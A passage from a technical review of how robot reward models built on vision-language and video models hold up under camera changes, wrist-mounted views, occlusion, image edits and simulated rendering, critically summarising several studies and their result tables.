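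The trained model also answered "N/A" to 11.7% of the cross-view questions that had a valid answer, compared with 0.1% of the same-view ones. A refusal has no numerical error, so the cross-view error of 15.2 presumably excludes these questions. Counting each refusal as a guess of 50% would raise that error to about 17.0 and its gap from the same-view error to 6.7 points. GPT-5 refused 1.8% of the cross-view questions, and the same adjustment gives it an error of 20.7 and a gap of 6.1. ProgressLM is still more accurate than GPT-5 after the adjustment, but changing the camera increases its error by about as much.

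Some of those refusals may be right, because the benchmark counts a cross-view frame as answerable even when the arm hides the object and nobody could judge progress from it. Its unanswerable questions come from deliberate mismatches, such as an edited image or a changed instruction.

ProgressLM may well also have trained on camera positions similar to those in Progress-Bench. Zhang and colleagues built its training set, including cross-view pairs, from the same four kinds of robot with the same procedure, though the tasks differ. In Tu and colleagues' simulated tests, the error on two tasks doubled only when the camera moved well outside the training range, and it is unclear whether Progress-Bench contains any comparable shift.

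A separate test used 587 images of people doing household tasks by hand, filmed from above. Each image came from a different performance than the demonstration. ProgressLM had an error of 15.5% and a rank correlation of 88.9, so it can handle a new attempt as well as a new camera. Neither test combines the two, although a robot in use would face both. Zhang and colleagues propose using the score as a reward but did not train a policy on it.

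### A success detector moved from the front camera to the back

In an older study, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to judge only whether a robot had succeeded. A real arm inserted small, medium and large gears in a basket or removed them. The model answered questions such as whether the robot had inserted a gear, without seeing a demonstration. Du and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 human-labelled attempts, all filmed by the basket's front camera, and then tested it on video from the back camera.

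For comparison, they used six separate ResNet-18 image classifiers, one tuned for each task by the robotics team. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%:

| Task | Flamingo, front | Flamingo, back | ResNet, front | ResNet, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 96.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Insert medium gear | 94.4% | 89.8% | 98.4% | 53.1% |
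| Insert large gear | 95.0% | 89.7% | 99.1% | 50.9% |
| Remove small gear | 82.1% | 76.7% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Remove medium gear | 83.4% | 75.9% | 98.7% | 53.8% |
| Remove large gear | 87.2% | 79.4% | 98.4% | 72.8% |

The classifiers beat Flamingo in every comparison from the front view. From the back, three of the six classifiers performed close to chance, while Flamingo's accuracy fell by only about 5 to 8 points, and it did better than the classifiers on five tasks. On the insertion tasks, Flamingo's error rate roughly doubled, from about 5% to about 10%.

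The front-camera figures are inflated for both systems because that test set included all the training attempts as well as 2,076 new ones. Some of the drop with the back camera could therefore come from losing the images seen in training rather than from the change in viewpoint. Du and colleagues suggest that Flamingo's varied pretraining made it more robust. This is plausible, but Flamingo also differed from the classifiers in size, in using short clips instead of single frames, and in learning all six tasks together.

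They call the back-camera test zero-shot because they did no further training on that view, although Flamingo had already been trained as a reward model. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo performed at about chance on their simulated household tasks and on videos of people.

Asking whether a gear is on its peg is also a favourable case, because the answer is yes or no and each camera probably has a clear view of the peg at the end. A model can answer correctly from a new angle and still misjudge whether a gripper is 40% or 60% of the way to its target.

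Small differences in accuracy between detectors may not matter much for learning. Du and colleagues used each detector to select successful demonstrations, then trained a policy to imitate each selection. The policy inserted the large gear in 30% of 100 attempts when trained on Flamingo's selection and 33% when trained on the classifier's. They used the in-domain detectors, so the result doesn't show how mistakes made with the back camera's view would affect a policy.

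### A benchmark that mixes its disturbances

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a third kind of benchmark, for a reward that is not a vision-language score. The method passes a failed attempt through a network pretrained on robot video and gives a higher reward the closer the output is to those of successful attempts. This comparison does not use the task sentence.

The benchmark has 700 successful and 300 failed attempts. The clips include changes of camera, lighting and background, as well as added objects and sensor noise. Two measures test whether the score rises steadily over a successful clip, and three test how well the scores separate successes from failures. On five real-robot tasks, the rank correlation between score and time averaged 0.989.

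This number is weak evidence about the effect of changing the camera, because it averages the results for all the disturbances. If a fifth of the clips had a changed camera and scored 0.90 while the rest scored 0.99, the average would still be 0.97.

The scoring procedure also makes the scores of successful clips less sensitive to a change of camera. The team compares growing portions of each successful clip with the whole clip, so both come from the same recording. They then rescale the distances so that the closest portion scores 1 and the farthest scores 0. The last portion is the whole clip minus one frame, so a success will almost always end at or near 1 from any viewpoint. This also makes successes easier to separate from failures, whose scores come from distances to other clips.

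Rescaling does not guarantee this correlation, though. Under the same rescaling, comparing raw pixels gave curves that jumped only in the last few frames, and a general-purpose encoder gave curves that rose and fell erratically. But the team chose the successful clips by hand for steady progress, with no dropped objects or backtracking. As the survey points out, clips like these cannot separate real progress from elapsed time.

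Fei and colleagues tested policies on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that reports each kind of disturbance separately. Training with their reward raised a policy's success from 25.7% to 70.4% under changed lighting, from 6.4% to 35.3% under sensor noise, and from 3.2% to only 17.1% under changed cameras. The remaining failures come from the policy's own vision, not the reward, but they show that a single average over cameras, lights and noise can hide large differences.

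## Wrist cameras, outside cameras and hidden objects

Most of the comparisons so far were between positions of an outside camera. Putting the camera on the robot's hand changes more, because the hand's movement then determines what is in the picture.

An outside camera usually shows the table, the objects and the goal together, but the arm often blocks its view of the object just as the fingers close. A wrist camera looks past the fingers at whatever the hand is approaching, so the rest of the arm rarely blocks its view, but it shows a much smaller area. With a 300-pixel focal length and an image 256 pixels wide, a wrist camera 15 cm above the table shows a strip about 13 cm wide, in which a 4 cm cube spans 80 pixels. An outside camera with the same lens at 1 m shows about 85 cm of table, and the cube spans 12 pixels.

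If a bowl is 30 cm from the cube, the wrist image does not show it when the gripper grasps the cube. While the gripper carries the cube, the cube stays in the same part of the image and only the background moves. Until the bowl comes into view, a scorer has to judge progress from the tabletop moving past. By then, the cube may cover the spot where it will land.

### Where the wrist camera did best

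*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) compared a wrist camera with two outside cameras in a simulated kitchen. ROVER is a zero-shot prompting method. The model splits the task into subtasks, such as grasping the cheese and then placing it in the cabinet, and estimates progress on the current subtask frame by frame. It receives at most three frames at a time: the first frame of the subtask, the previous frame and the new one. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team compared ROVER with Generative Value Learning and with a version of it that doesn't shuffle the frames.

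The videos came from RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens that includes demonstrations in which people steer the robot. Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions at chosen points in a demonstration, then either ended the attempt there or moved the robot gradually back towards a later point in the demonstration. This gave 543 videos of 27 tasks, about 20 per task, each in a randomly chosen kitchen. In the worst pick-and-place videos the robot never approaches the object, and in the best it finishes almost as well as the human did. A model that only counts frames therefore does badly on many of the videos.

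The progress labels come from the simulator's stored positions. At each time $t$ the team computed a distance

$$d_t = (1-\beta)\,y^{\text{hand}}_t + \beta\,y^{\text{goal}}_t + u_t,$$

where $y^{\text{hand}}_t$ is the distance from the gripper's contact points to the matching points on the object, $y^{\text{goal}}_t$ is the distance from the object to its goal, and $\beta$ is a weight that they set by hand for each subtask. The last term, $u_t$, is the distance to the next key moment of the human demonstration. It gives the robot credit for a necessary detour around an obstacle, which the straight-line distances would count as a step backwards. The team then turned the distances into progress values from 0 to 1 within each subtask and chained the subtasks together.

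All the methods did best with the wrist camera, so the team used that view for its main results. The other two cameras stood to the left and right of the robot, far enough away to show the whole arm. With either of them, every method's predicted progress correlated less well with true progress, and the model's written descriptions of frames contradicted the simulator more often. ROVER did better than the other methods with every camera. The team showed the comparison in two bar charts and gave no figures for the drop in the text. Even with the wrist camera, the correlation on near-expert attempts was only around 0.5 or above in most groups of tasks.

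Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the outside cameras did worse because the arm or other objects sometimes hid the object or the gripper. This is plausible, but they did not test it. At least two other explanations fit. The object is much smaller in the outside images, as the 80 and 12 pixels above show. The labels may also favour the wrist camera, because one of their main components is the distance from hand to object. A wrist camera shows this distance directly, since the object grows in the picture as the hand approaches.

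The simulator could separate these explanations, because it can compute how much of the object each camera shows in every frame. If occlusion is the cause, the side cameras' errors should cluster in frames where little of the object is visible, and the wrist camera should do no better than them in the rest. If the labels are the cause, the wrist camera should do well while the hand approaches the object and worse while it carries the object to the goal. Some researchers have also tested the effect of hiding an object by covering part of an otherwise unchanged image.

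The correlation can't show whether a score of 0.6 from the wrist camera means the same as 0.6 from the left camera, and neither can an ordering score computed for each clip.

### Where the front camera did best

Ma and colleagues reached a different ranking with the same Gemini model and Generative Value Learning, one of the methods Schroeder and colleagues tested. They used recordings from ALOHA, a physical two-armed robot with one camera looking down from above, one facing the table from the front, and one on each wrist. The recordings contained two human-steered demonstrations of each of 250 household tasks, such as folding a dress and taking gears off a board.

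The front camera gave the best average rank agreement when the model had no examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the front camera's pictures look most like ordinary photographs, while the view from a gripper is unusual. They did not test this explanation either.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Each ALOHA wrist camera follows only one of two hands, so it may show little of the work when the other hand is doing it. Ma and colleagues measured whether scores rose over time on the ALOHA clips, which were all human demonstrations on a real robot. Schroeder and colleagues compared scores with measured distances on simulated RoboCasa clips, many of which were failures. The best camera appears to depend on the robot and the task, and neither study supports a general preference for one mounting. On Tu and colleagues' physical arm, fine-tuned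 models did about equally well from the fixed camera and the wrist camera.

Ma and colleagues also gave the model one example, a shuffled video of another attempt labeled with the correct percentages. This improved the scores from all four cameras. From the top-down camera, which they used for their main results, the median rank agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.37. They conclude that a few examples can make up for a poor camera view.

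Like further training, an example video should help with an unfamiliar view but not with one that leaves out the object, because a video of an earlier attempt can't show whether the cube landed in the cup this time. The model can learn from the example what a normal attempt looks like from that camera, then order the new frames by matching them to it. On successful demonstrations this produces the right order even if the decisive object is out of sight throughout. Failed attempts with the same hidden object would have been a harder test.

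A camera can also have a clear view and still show too little. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues used one-example scores from the top-down camera to train policies by imitation. Each recorded action counted in proportion to

$$\exp\big(\tau\,(v_{k+1} - v_k)\big),$$

where $v_k$ is the score before the action, $v_{k+1}$ is the score after it, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference matters. Actions that raised the score therefore had more influence on the policy. The team ran ten trials per task:

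| Task | Plain imitation | Weighted by scores | Rank agreement of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Hand over banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Put bowl in rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Fold dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Open drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |

The weighting hurt performance on the two tasks with the lowest rank agreement. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the camera, whose images were too coarse to show how far the drawer had opened or whether a gear had come off. A wrist camera would be the obvious remedy because it magnifies these details, but they did not repeat the training with one or try giving the model several views at once. With ten trials per task, a change of two successes can easily be luck, though the low rank agreement on the same two tasks makes their explanation more believable.

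### One reward from several cameras

A robot may not need a scorer with a complete view at every moment if it can learn from different cameras at different times. Luo and colleagues built MVR on this idea and used it to train simulated arms as well as humanoids. Their scorer is ViCLIP, used zero-shot, a model with 428 million parameters that measures how well a video matches a sentence.

Four outside cameras surround the robot at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. During training, the program renders about one attempt in nine as a video from one randomly chosen camera, and ViCLIP scores 64-frame pieces of it. A small network $f$ then learns from these scores how relevant each state is to the task. Its input is the simulator's state, such as the joint angles, not images.

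Luo and colleagues train $f$ on comparisons between videos. For two videos with ViCLIP scores $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$, the probability that A matches the sentence better is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\psi_A - \psi_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

They compute the same probability from the average of $f$ over the states in each video and train $f$ until the two probabilities agree. A second training term encourages similar internal codes for movements whose videos ViCLIP scores as similar.

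Choosing the camera at random removes most of the effect of a constant offset between cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that movement A deserves a score 0.02 higher than movement B, and the front camera adds 0.10 to the score of everything it films. If the front camera films A and a side camera films B, A leads by 0.12. If they swap, A trails by 0.08. If the same camera films both, A leads by 0.02. Over the four equally likely pairings, the lead averages 0.02, which is correct. The network can't learn the offset because its input doesn't identify the camera. If A and B are indistinguishable from one camera, the average lead still halves, as it does when a scorer averages two cameras.

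The reward adds the result to the ordinary task reward:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\big].$$

The states $s'$ come from the ten pieces of past behaviour with the highest ViCLIP scores so far. The researchers chose whichever value of $w$ worked best out of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The added part is higher when the robot's current state looks more relevant than those in its best past attempts. The offset can return here because the program picks the ten pieces by raw score. Luo and colleagues note that frontal views often score higher, so attempts filmed by the frontal camera may be over-represented among the ten.

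They describe the added reward as disappearing once the robot moves like its best examples, but by their formula it approaches $w \log \sigma(0) \approx -0.69w$. Like any reward that is always negative, it slightly favours short attempts when their length can vary.

### What the extra views contributed

The strongest result from MVR is on Pole, a task where a humanoid must walk through a dense forest of thin poles without touching them. The poles hide different parts of the body depending on the camera angle. With the task reward alone, the robot's return (its total task reward over an attempt) averaged 602, with a standard deviation of 192 across training runs. With MVR it averaged 956, with a standard deviation of 13. This shows that the visual scores helped a lot in a scene with heavy occlusion, but Luo and colleagues did not report MVR with one camera on this task, so the result doesn't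 show whether using four cameras helped.

They did compare one camera with four on other humanoid tasks, with three training runs each. Every run also used the task reward, and the maximum return is 1,000:

| Task | 0° only | 90° only | 180° only | 270° only | Random camera per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Walk over slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
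| Sit on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

The side cameras worked best for sitting. Luo and colleagues explain that the gap between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side, which fits the earlier point about distances along the line of sight.

Random cameras scored higher than the average single camera by 73 points on running, 109 on slopes and 166 on sitting. That comparison is the fairest one for a laboratory that doesn't know in advance which camera is best. Compared with the best single camera, random cameras scored 126 points lower on running, 77 higher on slopes and 33 higher on sitting. The last two gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 100 for both setups on both tasks.

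Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised the returns on these three tasks by 98, 96 and 98. Those figures match the table only if the single view is the 90-degree camera. On running, four views gave a lower return than the 180-degree camera alone.

They also tried rendering all four cameras for each attempt and giving ViCLIP the four videos joined together. This provides more views of each moment but takes four times as much rendering. The joined videos did worse than one random camera on all four tasks, and on sitting they did no better than the task reward alone (511 against 512). The researchers think joining the videos broke up the motion, since ViCLIP is meant for one continuous clip.

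### Adding a camera on the hand

Luo and colleagues also added a hand camera to the possible viewpoints on ten tabletop tasks in MetaWorld. They trained five policies per task and setup. The average success rate was 0.44 with the task reward alone, 0.54 with outside cameras and 0.51 with the hand camera included. Five tasks gave the same result with and without the hand camera, and the other five changed:

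| Task | Task reward only | Outside cameras | Outside and hand cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cylinder past a wall | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Unplug a peg | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Push a block back | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pull a stick | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Place a cube on a shelf | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that a hand camera helps when success depends on contact between the gripper and the object, and that it may distract on tasks that need mostly broad arm movements. The first two rows fit this, but the last two don't, because pulling a stick and placing a cube both start with a grasp. Losing sight of the goal could explain the shelf result, but pushing a cylinder past a wall also has a goal to reach, and the hand camera did better there.

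The results are too noisy to settle the question. On the wall task, the standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.40 over five runs, so the gap of 0.20 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.28. The average loss of 0.03 is also well within the noise.

The humanoid and tabletop results also provide little evidence about whether the reward could come entirely from camera images. When Luo and colleagues removed the task reward on four humanoid tasks, returns stayed below 10 out of 1,000. In their other experiments, the task reward already defined success, and the camera-based reward only had to add guidance.

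### Final frames from other cameras

Many robots have several cameras, and the simplest way to use the extra ones is to take one picture from each at the end, when the arm may have moved out of the way. In *RoboJev*, Josef Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model that works this way and judges whole attempts. The model receives the task sentence, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from every other available camera. It outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded, based on how strongly it favors the answer "true" over "false".

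Chen tested the model on 268 attempts by SO-101, a small robot arm, with a front camera and final frames from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The balanced accuracy was 95.2%. It was 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside the robot-specific training data, where the model received only the main camera's frames. The two sets differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra cameras.

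Chen also tested the starting model, before the robot training, with four frames from the main camera and with the full ten-frame input. The second measure below is the probability that the model scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Test set | Extra final frames in the ten-frame input | Four frames | Ten frames plus any extra views |
|---|---|---|---|
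| SO-101, balanced accuracy | Overhead and wrist | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| SO-101, ranking | Overhead and wrist | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Other robots, balanced accuracy | None | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Other robots, ranking | None | 0.880 | 0.900 |

The fuller input helped slightly when it included no extra cameras and made almost no difference when it included them. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from the final frames, because the ranking on SO-101 was already close to perfect and the wording of the prompt changed along with the number of frames. Running the same ten frames with and without the extra pictures would have isolated their effect.

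The only direct comparison covers two ring-placement clips that Chen chose to illustrate the method. With all three cameras, the estimated probability of success was 0.995 for the successful attempt and 0.022 for the failed one. With the front camera alone, it was 0.988 and 0.026. The extra cameras slightly improved both estimates, but the front camera alone was enough to tell the success from the failure.

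The trained model also performed worse when it received only final frames, with its ranking measure falling from 0.890 to 0.776 on robots outside the training data. Some outcomes, such as a spill or a brief contact, may leave little trace in the final frame.

### When neither view is enough

Chen also had one person label 200 attempts from public collections, and left the 65 with unclear outcomes out of the accuracy figures. Chen notes that in wrist-camera videos the object or the target is often out of sight, so the video doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. The model still returns a probability for such a clip, and a training program would use it as a reward like any other.

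A second camera helps only when it shows something the first one misses. As a made-up example, suppose the arm blocks the outside camera in 30% of frames and the wrist camera misses the goal in 40%. If these failures are independent, both cameras fail in 12% of frames. If they overlap as much as possible, both fail in 30%, and the wrist camera never shows the goal when the outside camera is blocked.

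Which camera has the better view depends on the phase of the task. During carrying, the wrist camera may not see the goal while the outside camera shows it clearly. During a grasp, the arm may block the outside camera while the wrist camera shows the fingers. Releasing an object is often the worst moment, because the hand blocks the outside camera's view and the object blocks the wrist camera's. A camera with a clear view from the far side of the table would help more at that point than a second one on the hand.

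A policy that moves the hand also moves the wrist camera, so during training it may find viewpoints from which an unfinished task earns a high score. It can't move a fixed outside camera, although it can still hide things from that camera behind the robot's arm. None of the wrist-camera experiments here trained a policy on the camera's score alone, so they don't show how often policies would find such viewpoints.

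Sometimes the robot can let go, move its arm aside and take another picture, and most outside cameras would then show whether the cube is in the bowl. This works for judging success at the end of an attempt but not for a reward at every step, because the robot would have to stop and withdraw each time. Some states also look the same from every angle. For example, pictures of a loose screw and a tight one can be identical, and only another kind of sensor, such as one that measures torque, could distinguish them.

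## Tests that cover, warp or recolour the image

Researchers can also test a reward model without a second camera by editing the pixels of a real recording and scoring the edited version. The robot does the same thing in both versions, so any change in the score comes from the edit. The method can also isolate one change at a time. For example, a green tint changes only the colours, and a black box hides only what lies under it.

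### A shirt-folding video edited four ways

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, ran a small test of this kind. Their reward model compares video with video and takes no task sentence, so it is not a vision-language model, but the same test would work on one. It needs a single successful demonstration, which a program cuts into overlapping five-frame clips. Clip $j$ gets a progress value $\pi_j$ from 0 to 1 according to its position in time. The program compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip of the demonstration and picks the best match, $j^*$. The progress estimate is then

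$$p_t = \begin{cases}\max(p_{t-1},\ \pi_{j^*}) & \text{if the match is strong enough,}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot receives a progress reward of 1 when the estimate rises and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for a strong match, the program compares the demonstration with itself, takes the highest score for each clip and subtracts 0.5.

The team made four edited versions of one video in which a two-armed robot successfully folded a shirt. They added white spots and halos to imitate glare, tinted the frames green, covered part of the image with a black box, and warped the image as if the camera had turned. They scored each version against a different, unedited demonstration. In all four cases, the progress curve stayed close to a straight line from 0 to 1, which they took to be the true progress. They show the curves but give no error figures.

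This is weak evidence of robustness. The attempt succeeded, and the straight line treats progress as proportional to time, so a method that only counted frames would have passed. The formula also hides brief failures because it never lets the estimate fall. If an edit spoiled every match from step 41 to step 50 of a 100-step video, the estimate would stay at 0.40 and then jump to 0.51 at the next good match, and the average error over the whole video would be only 0.0055. A false match with a late part of the demonstration would have shown up in this test, because the curve would have jumped up early and stayed there. None of the four edits seems to have caused that in this video.

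The test did not include a failed attempt. In a separate comparison without edits, a failed folding attempt earned half as much reward as a successful one. If the team had put the black box over both videos, they could have checked whether that ratio rose towards 1. Liang, Lin and colleagues likewise point out that nobody has tested RARM's match threshold against what the camera shows. The tint is also a fairly easy case, because the model's training included random colour changes.

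Two similar tests changed the lighting. *ProgressVLA* (2026) compared two progress estimators on one expert recording of bowl stacking under unfamiliar light. The pretrained estimator's output rose steadily, while the output of the one trained from scratch levelled off before the end. In *PALM* (2026), the estimate for one subtask kept rising through sudden lighting changes, with small dips. Each test also relied on a single task and a progress curve that was expected to rise.

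### A warp is not a new viewpoint

A warp moves the pixels of an image to new places. It can reproduce exactly what a camera would record after turning or zooming, as long as the camera stays in the same position. *Deep Visual Constraints* (2021), which uses such warps to train a robot planner, states this condition. For a camera that turns by $R$ and also moves by $\mathbf{t}$, a point at pixel $\mathbf{x}$ goes to

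$$\mathbf{x}' \sim K'\Big(R\,K^{-1}\mathbf{x} + \frac{\mathbf{t}}{Z}\Big),$$

where $K$ and $K'$ describe the lens before and after, $Z$ is the point's depth, and $\sim$ means equal up to scale. Without movement, $\mathbf{t}$ is zero and the depth drops out, so the old image contains all the necessary information except at its edges. With movement, every pixel shifts by an amount that depends on its depth.

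For example, with a camera that has a 300-pixel focal length, a robot arm 0.6 m away could hide a cube 1 m away, just behind the arm's edge. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the arm shifts by 50 pixels in the image and the cube by 30. The 20-pixel difference can uncover a cube 12 pixels wide. Warping the original image cannot uncover the cube, because that image has no pixels of the cube to move.

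Flat scenes are an exception, since a warp can also reproduce how a flat surface looks after the camera moves. A shirt lying on a table is nearly flat, so shirt folding is one of the tasks where a warp comes closest to a real change of viewpoint. A warp would be less accurate when the camera is looking into a cup.

*Learning Dense Visual Descriptors using Image Augmentations for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2022) trained a network on warped images to find matching points, then tested it on real movements of a wrist camera. The training carried over well to many movements, especially those parallel to the plane of the objects. But tilting the camera reveals some parts of the objects and hides others. Yang and colleagues list large viewpoint changes among RARM's likely weaknesses, so their warp test is evidence only that RARM tolerates a slightly misaligned camera.

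### Keeping the progress label when something blocks the view

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses edited images for both training and testing. Its reward model receives a "before" and an "after" picture and estimates the progress between them.

The tests start from recordings of successful attempts, some simulated and some by real robots. A program reads the instruction to find the target object and the type of movement, such as grasping or opening. It then chooses one edit for the whole recording and sets when it begins. For a grasp, an object blocking the view can appear from 18% of the way through the recording, and in most tasks it stays until the end. Background changes start with the first frame. For each frame and each camera, an image-editing model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) receives up to 13 unedited frames for reference, followed by the frame to edit. The prompt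 includes an instruction not to move the robot or change the camera angle.

The team treats four of the edits as harmless:

- a hand, board, box or piece of cloth in front of the area where the robot is working
- small changes to the background
- extra objects added, or irrelevant ones removed, away from the target
- a new colour for one or two objects that don't matter to the task

A frame with a harmless edit keeps its original progress label, which is its position in time from 0 to 1. Four other edits turn the attempt into a failure, for example by emptying the gripper or replacing the target. Those frames get the negative of their original label.

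The training target for a pair of pictures is the change in progress as a percentage of the largest change possible in that direction. If the before picture is at 0.4 and the after picture at 0.7, the target is $0.3/0.6 = 50\%$. If an edit has emptied the gripper in the after picture, that picture's label is −0.7 and the target is $-1.1/1.4 \approx -79\%$. If the after picture is the before picture with a hand in front, the target is 0.

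When the hand hides the gripper's fingers in the 0.7 picture, the target is still 50%. The picture would look the same if the gripper were empty, but the target should then be −79%. The edited training data never includes an empty gripper behind an inserted hand, because every recording starts out successful and gets only one edit. Training for a constant score therefore teaches the model to guess from context that the hidden part is going well.

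Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a new policy's attempts have already failed by this stage. The average label of the covered pictures is then $0.6 \times 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.14$, but a model that learned only from covered successes would give them about 0.7. No scorer can get every case right when the evidence is missing, but this one would also score the robot too high on average.

### The safeguards and the use of history

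Xu and colleagues allow the occluder to hide part of the target or the gripper, but not the whole image. The robot, the objects and their contacts must stay as they were, and the editor must not redraw the hidden area in a different state. These rules keep the label true, because the attempt behind the occluder is still successful, but they don't ensure that the image shows enough evidence for the label. The instructions place the occluder in front of the critical area, where even a small object can hide the deciding contact while leaving most of the image clear. The same type of edit applies to every available camera, so a second view may not help.

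To handle ambiguous images more generally, they give the model earlier frames, arranged in three-by-three panels. If the robot visibly grasped the cube before a person's hand passed in front of the camera, the earlier frames show the grasp, so keeping the label is reasonable.

In the tests on edited videos, however, the panels come from the unedited successful recording. The picture the model judges may have a hand over the gripper, while the panels show the gripper uncovered, even at moments after the hand appeared. In real use, the panels come from the robot's own video, so an occluder that stays in place would block the view in those panels too.

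The results are ordering scores, computed by adding up the predicted changes along each video:

| Model | Videos with harmless edits | Average of five kinds of test video |
|---|---|---|
| Older Robo-Dopamine, 8 billion parameters, no history | 0.939 | 0.958 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, no history | 0.906 | 0.967 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, with history panels | 0.958 | 0.986 |

Although the new model had trained on harmless edits, without history it did worse on them than the older model. The panels more than made up for this, but some of the gain probably comes from the clean pictures in them.

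The team did not report the four harmless edits separately, so the table also doesn't show how well the model handles occlusion alone. If the edits were equally common and the other three scored 0.98, an average of 0.906 would put the covered videos at only about 0.68. In one plotted example, a robot moves a sink's spout behind an occluder. The older model's estimate stayed near zero until late in the video and then jumped. The new model with panels followed the true order much better, but a gap remained near the end, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

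They also compared the new model with general-purpose models on judging whether a task was complete. The new model was right 96.1% of the time, against 81.1% for GPT-5.5, 79.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test used 60 recordings, and the percentages are consistent with 180 judgements, or three per recording. It measures overall accuracy, not how much each model's accuracy drops when something blocks the view.

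Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark offers a better check, because its reduced views come from real cameras and from attempts that often fail. These are Macro-F1 scores for predicting whether progress rose or fell, using one camera:

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, 3 billion parameters | 0.399 | 0.356 | 11% |
| Robo-Dopamine, 8 billion parameters | 0.442 | 0.388 | 12% |
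| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 4 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.452 | 12% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 8 billion parameters | 0.504 | 0.447 | 11% |

The new models are better overall but lose about the same share of their score as the older ones when the view gets worse. A poor camera angle differs from a hand in front of the lens, and these are preview versions, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from the edits. I would still give this comparison more weight than the ordering scores on edited videos.

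Training on edits did help policies in simulation. Xu and colleagues added the model's progress estimates to an ordinary task reward, with panels from the robot's own video:

| Reward model | Average success, three simulated tasks | Successful insertions, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, no history | 72.2% | 46 of 80 |
| History only | 75.1% | 67 of 80 |
| Edits only | 80.6% | 50 of 80 |
| Edits and history | 86.8% | 71 of 80 |

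The edits here include both failures and harmless changes, so the table doesn't show which kind helped. Learning to recognise an empty gripper may well account for most of the gain. The team trained each version once and did not report blocking a camera in either experiment.

### Which failures an edited image can reveal

Image edits are most useful for finding scores that depend on something irrelevant. If a green tint or a new object at the edge of the table changes the score, the model has misread the image, because the evidence about the task is still visible. Results from covering part of the image are harder to interpret, because the cover may hide that evidence, so a good model should sometimes change its score.

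A better test would cover different parts of the image separately and use failed attempts as well as successful ones. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) does some of this for policies by masking the target object, its destination or the point of contact. For a reward model that can use earlier frames, the correct results would be:

| What the edit covers | Should the score change? | Should success and failure still score differently? |
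|---|---|---|
| Background | No | Yes |
| The deciding spot, after the outcome was visible | No | Yes |
| The deciding spot, before and after the outcome | Yes, towards the average for such cases | No, if nothing else shows the outcome |

Training labels could follow the same logic. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) lowers the confidence of a label as cropping removes more of the image. For robots, a simulator could instead measure how much of the contact remains visible, because a thumb covering the gripper matters more than a board covering the back wall. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) makes nearly the opposite choice to Xu and colleagues and allows a reward of zero when essential evidence is missing. This avoids rewarding hidden failures, but it also penalises a robot whose good grasp is out of sight.

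A black box may also be too obvious a test. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested whether vision-language models decline to answer when they lack the information to do so. The models declined far more readily when the cause was a visible obstacle, such as a tunnel or wall, than when it was a less obvious gap, such as a video that ends early. A model that becomes cautious when it detects a black box might still guess when the robot's own arm hides the object.

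An edited clip, like any recording, can't show how a policy would respond to the reward. Only training a robot with a partly blocked camera would show whether the robot learns to shift its failures into the blocked area.

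## Comparisons of simulated and real images

Unlike an edited photograph, a simulated image is drawn entirely by software. If recent models interpret simulated images less accurately than photographs, as Rocamonde and colleagues suspected of CLIP in 2023, a reward that fails in a simulator might still work on a physical robot, and many reward tests in simulators would be too pessimistic. Two benchmarks, from November 2025 and March 2026, compare simulated images with real ones. They give little sign that recent models interpret good simulated images less accurately, but they leave out crude images like those associated with the 2023 failures.

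### Three kinds of rendering

Simulated images vary widely in realism. A stylised rendering is a diagram, such as the bare curve and simple car of the original MountainCar. A plain rendering, such as the standard simulated humanoid, shows three-dimensional bodies in uniform colours against an almost empty background. A near-photographic rendering has textured materials, furnished rooms, and shadows and reflections computed by tracing rays of light through the scene.

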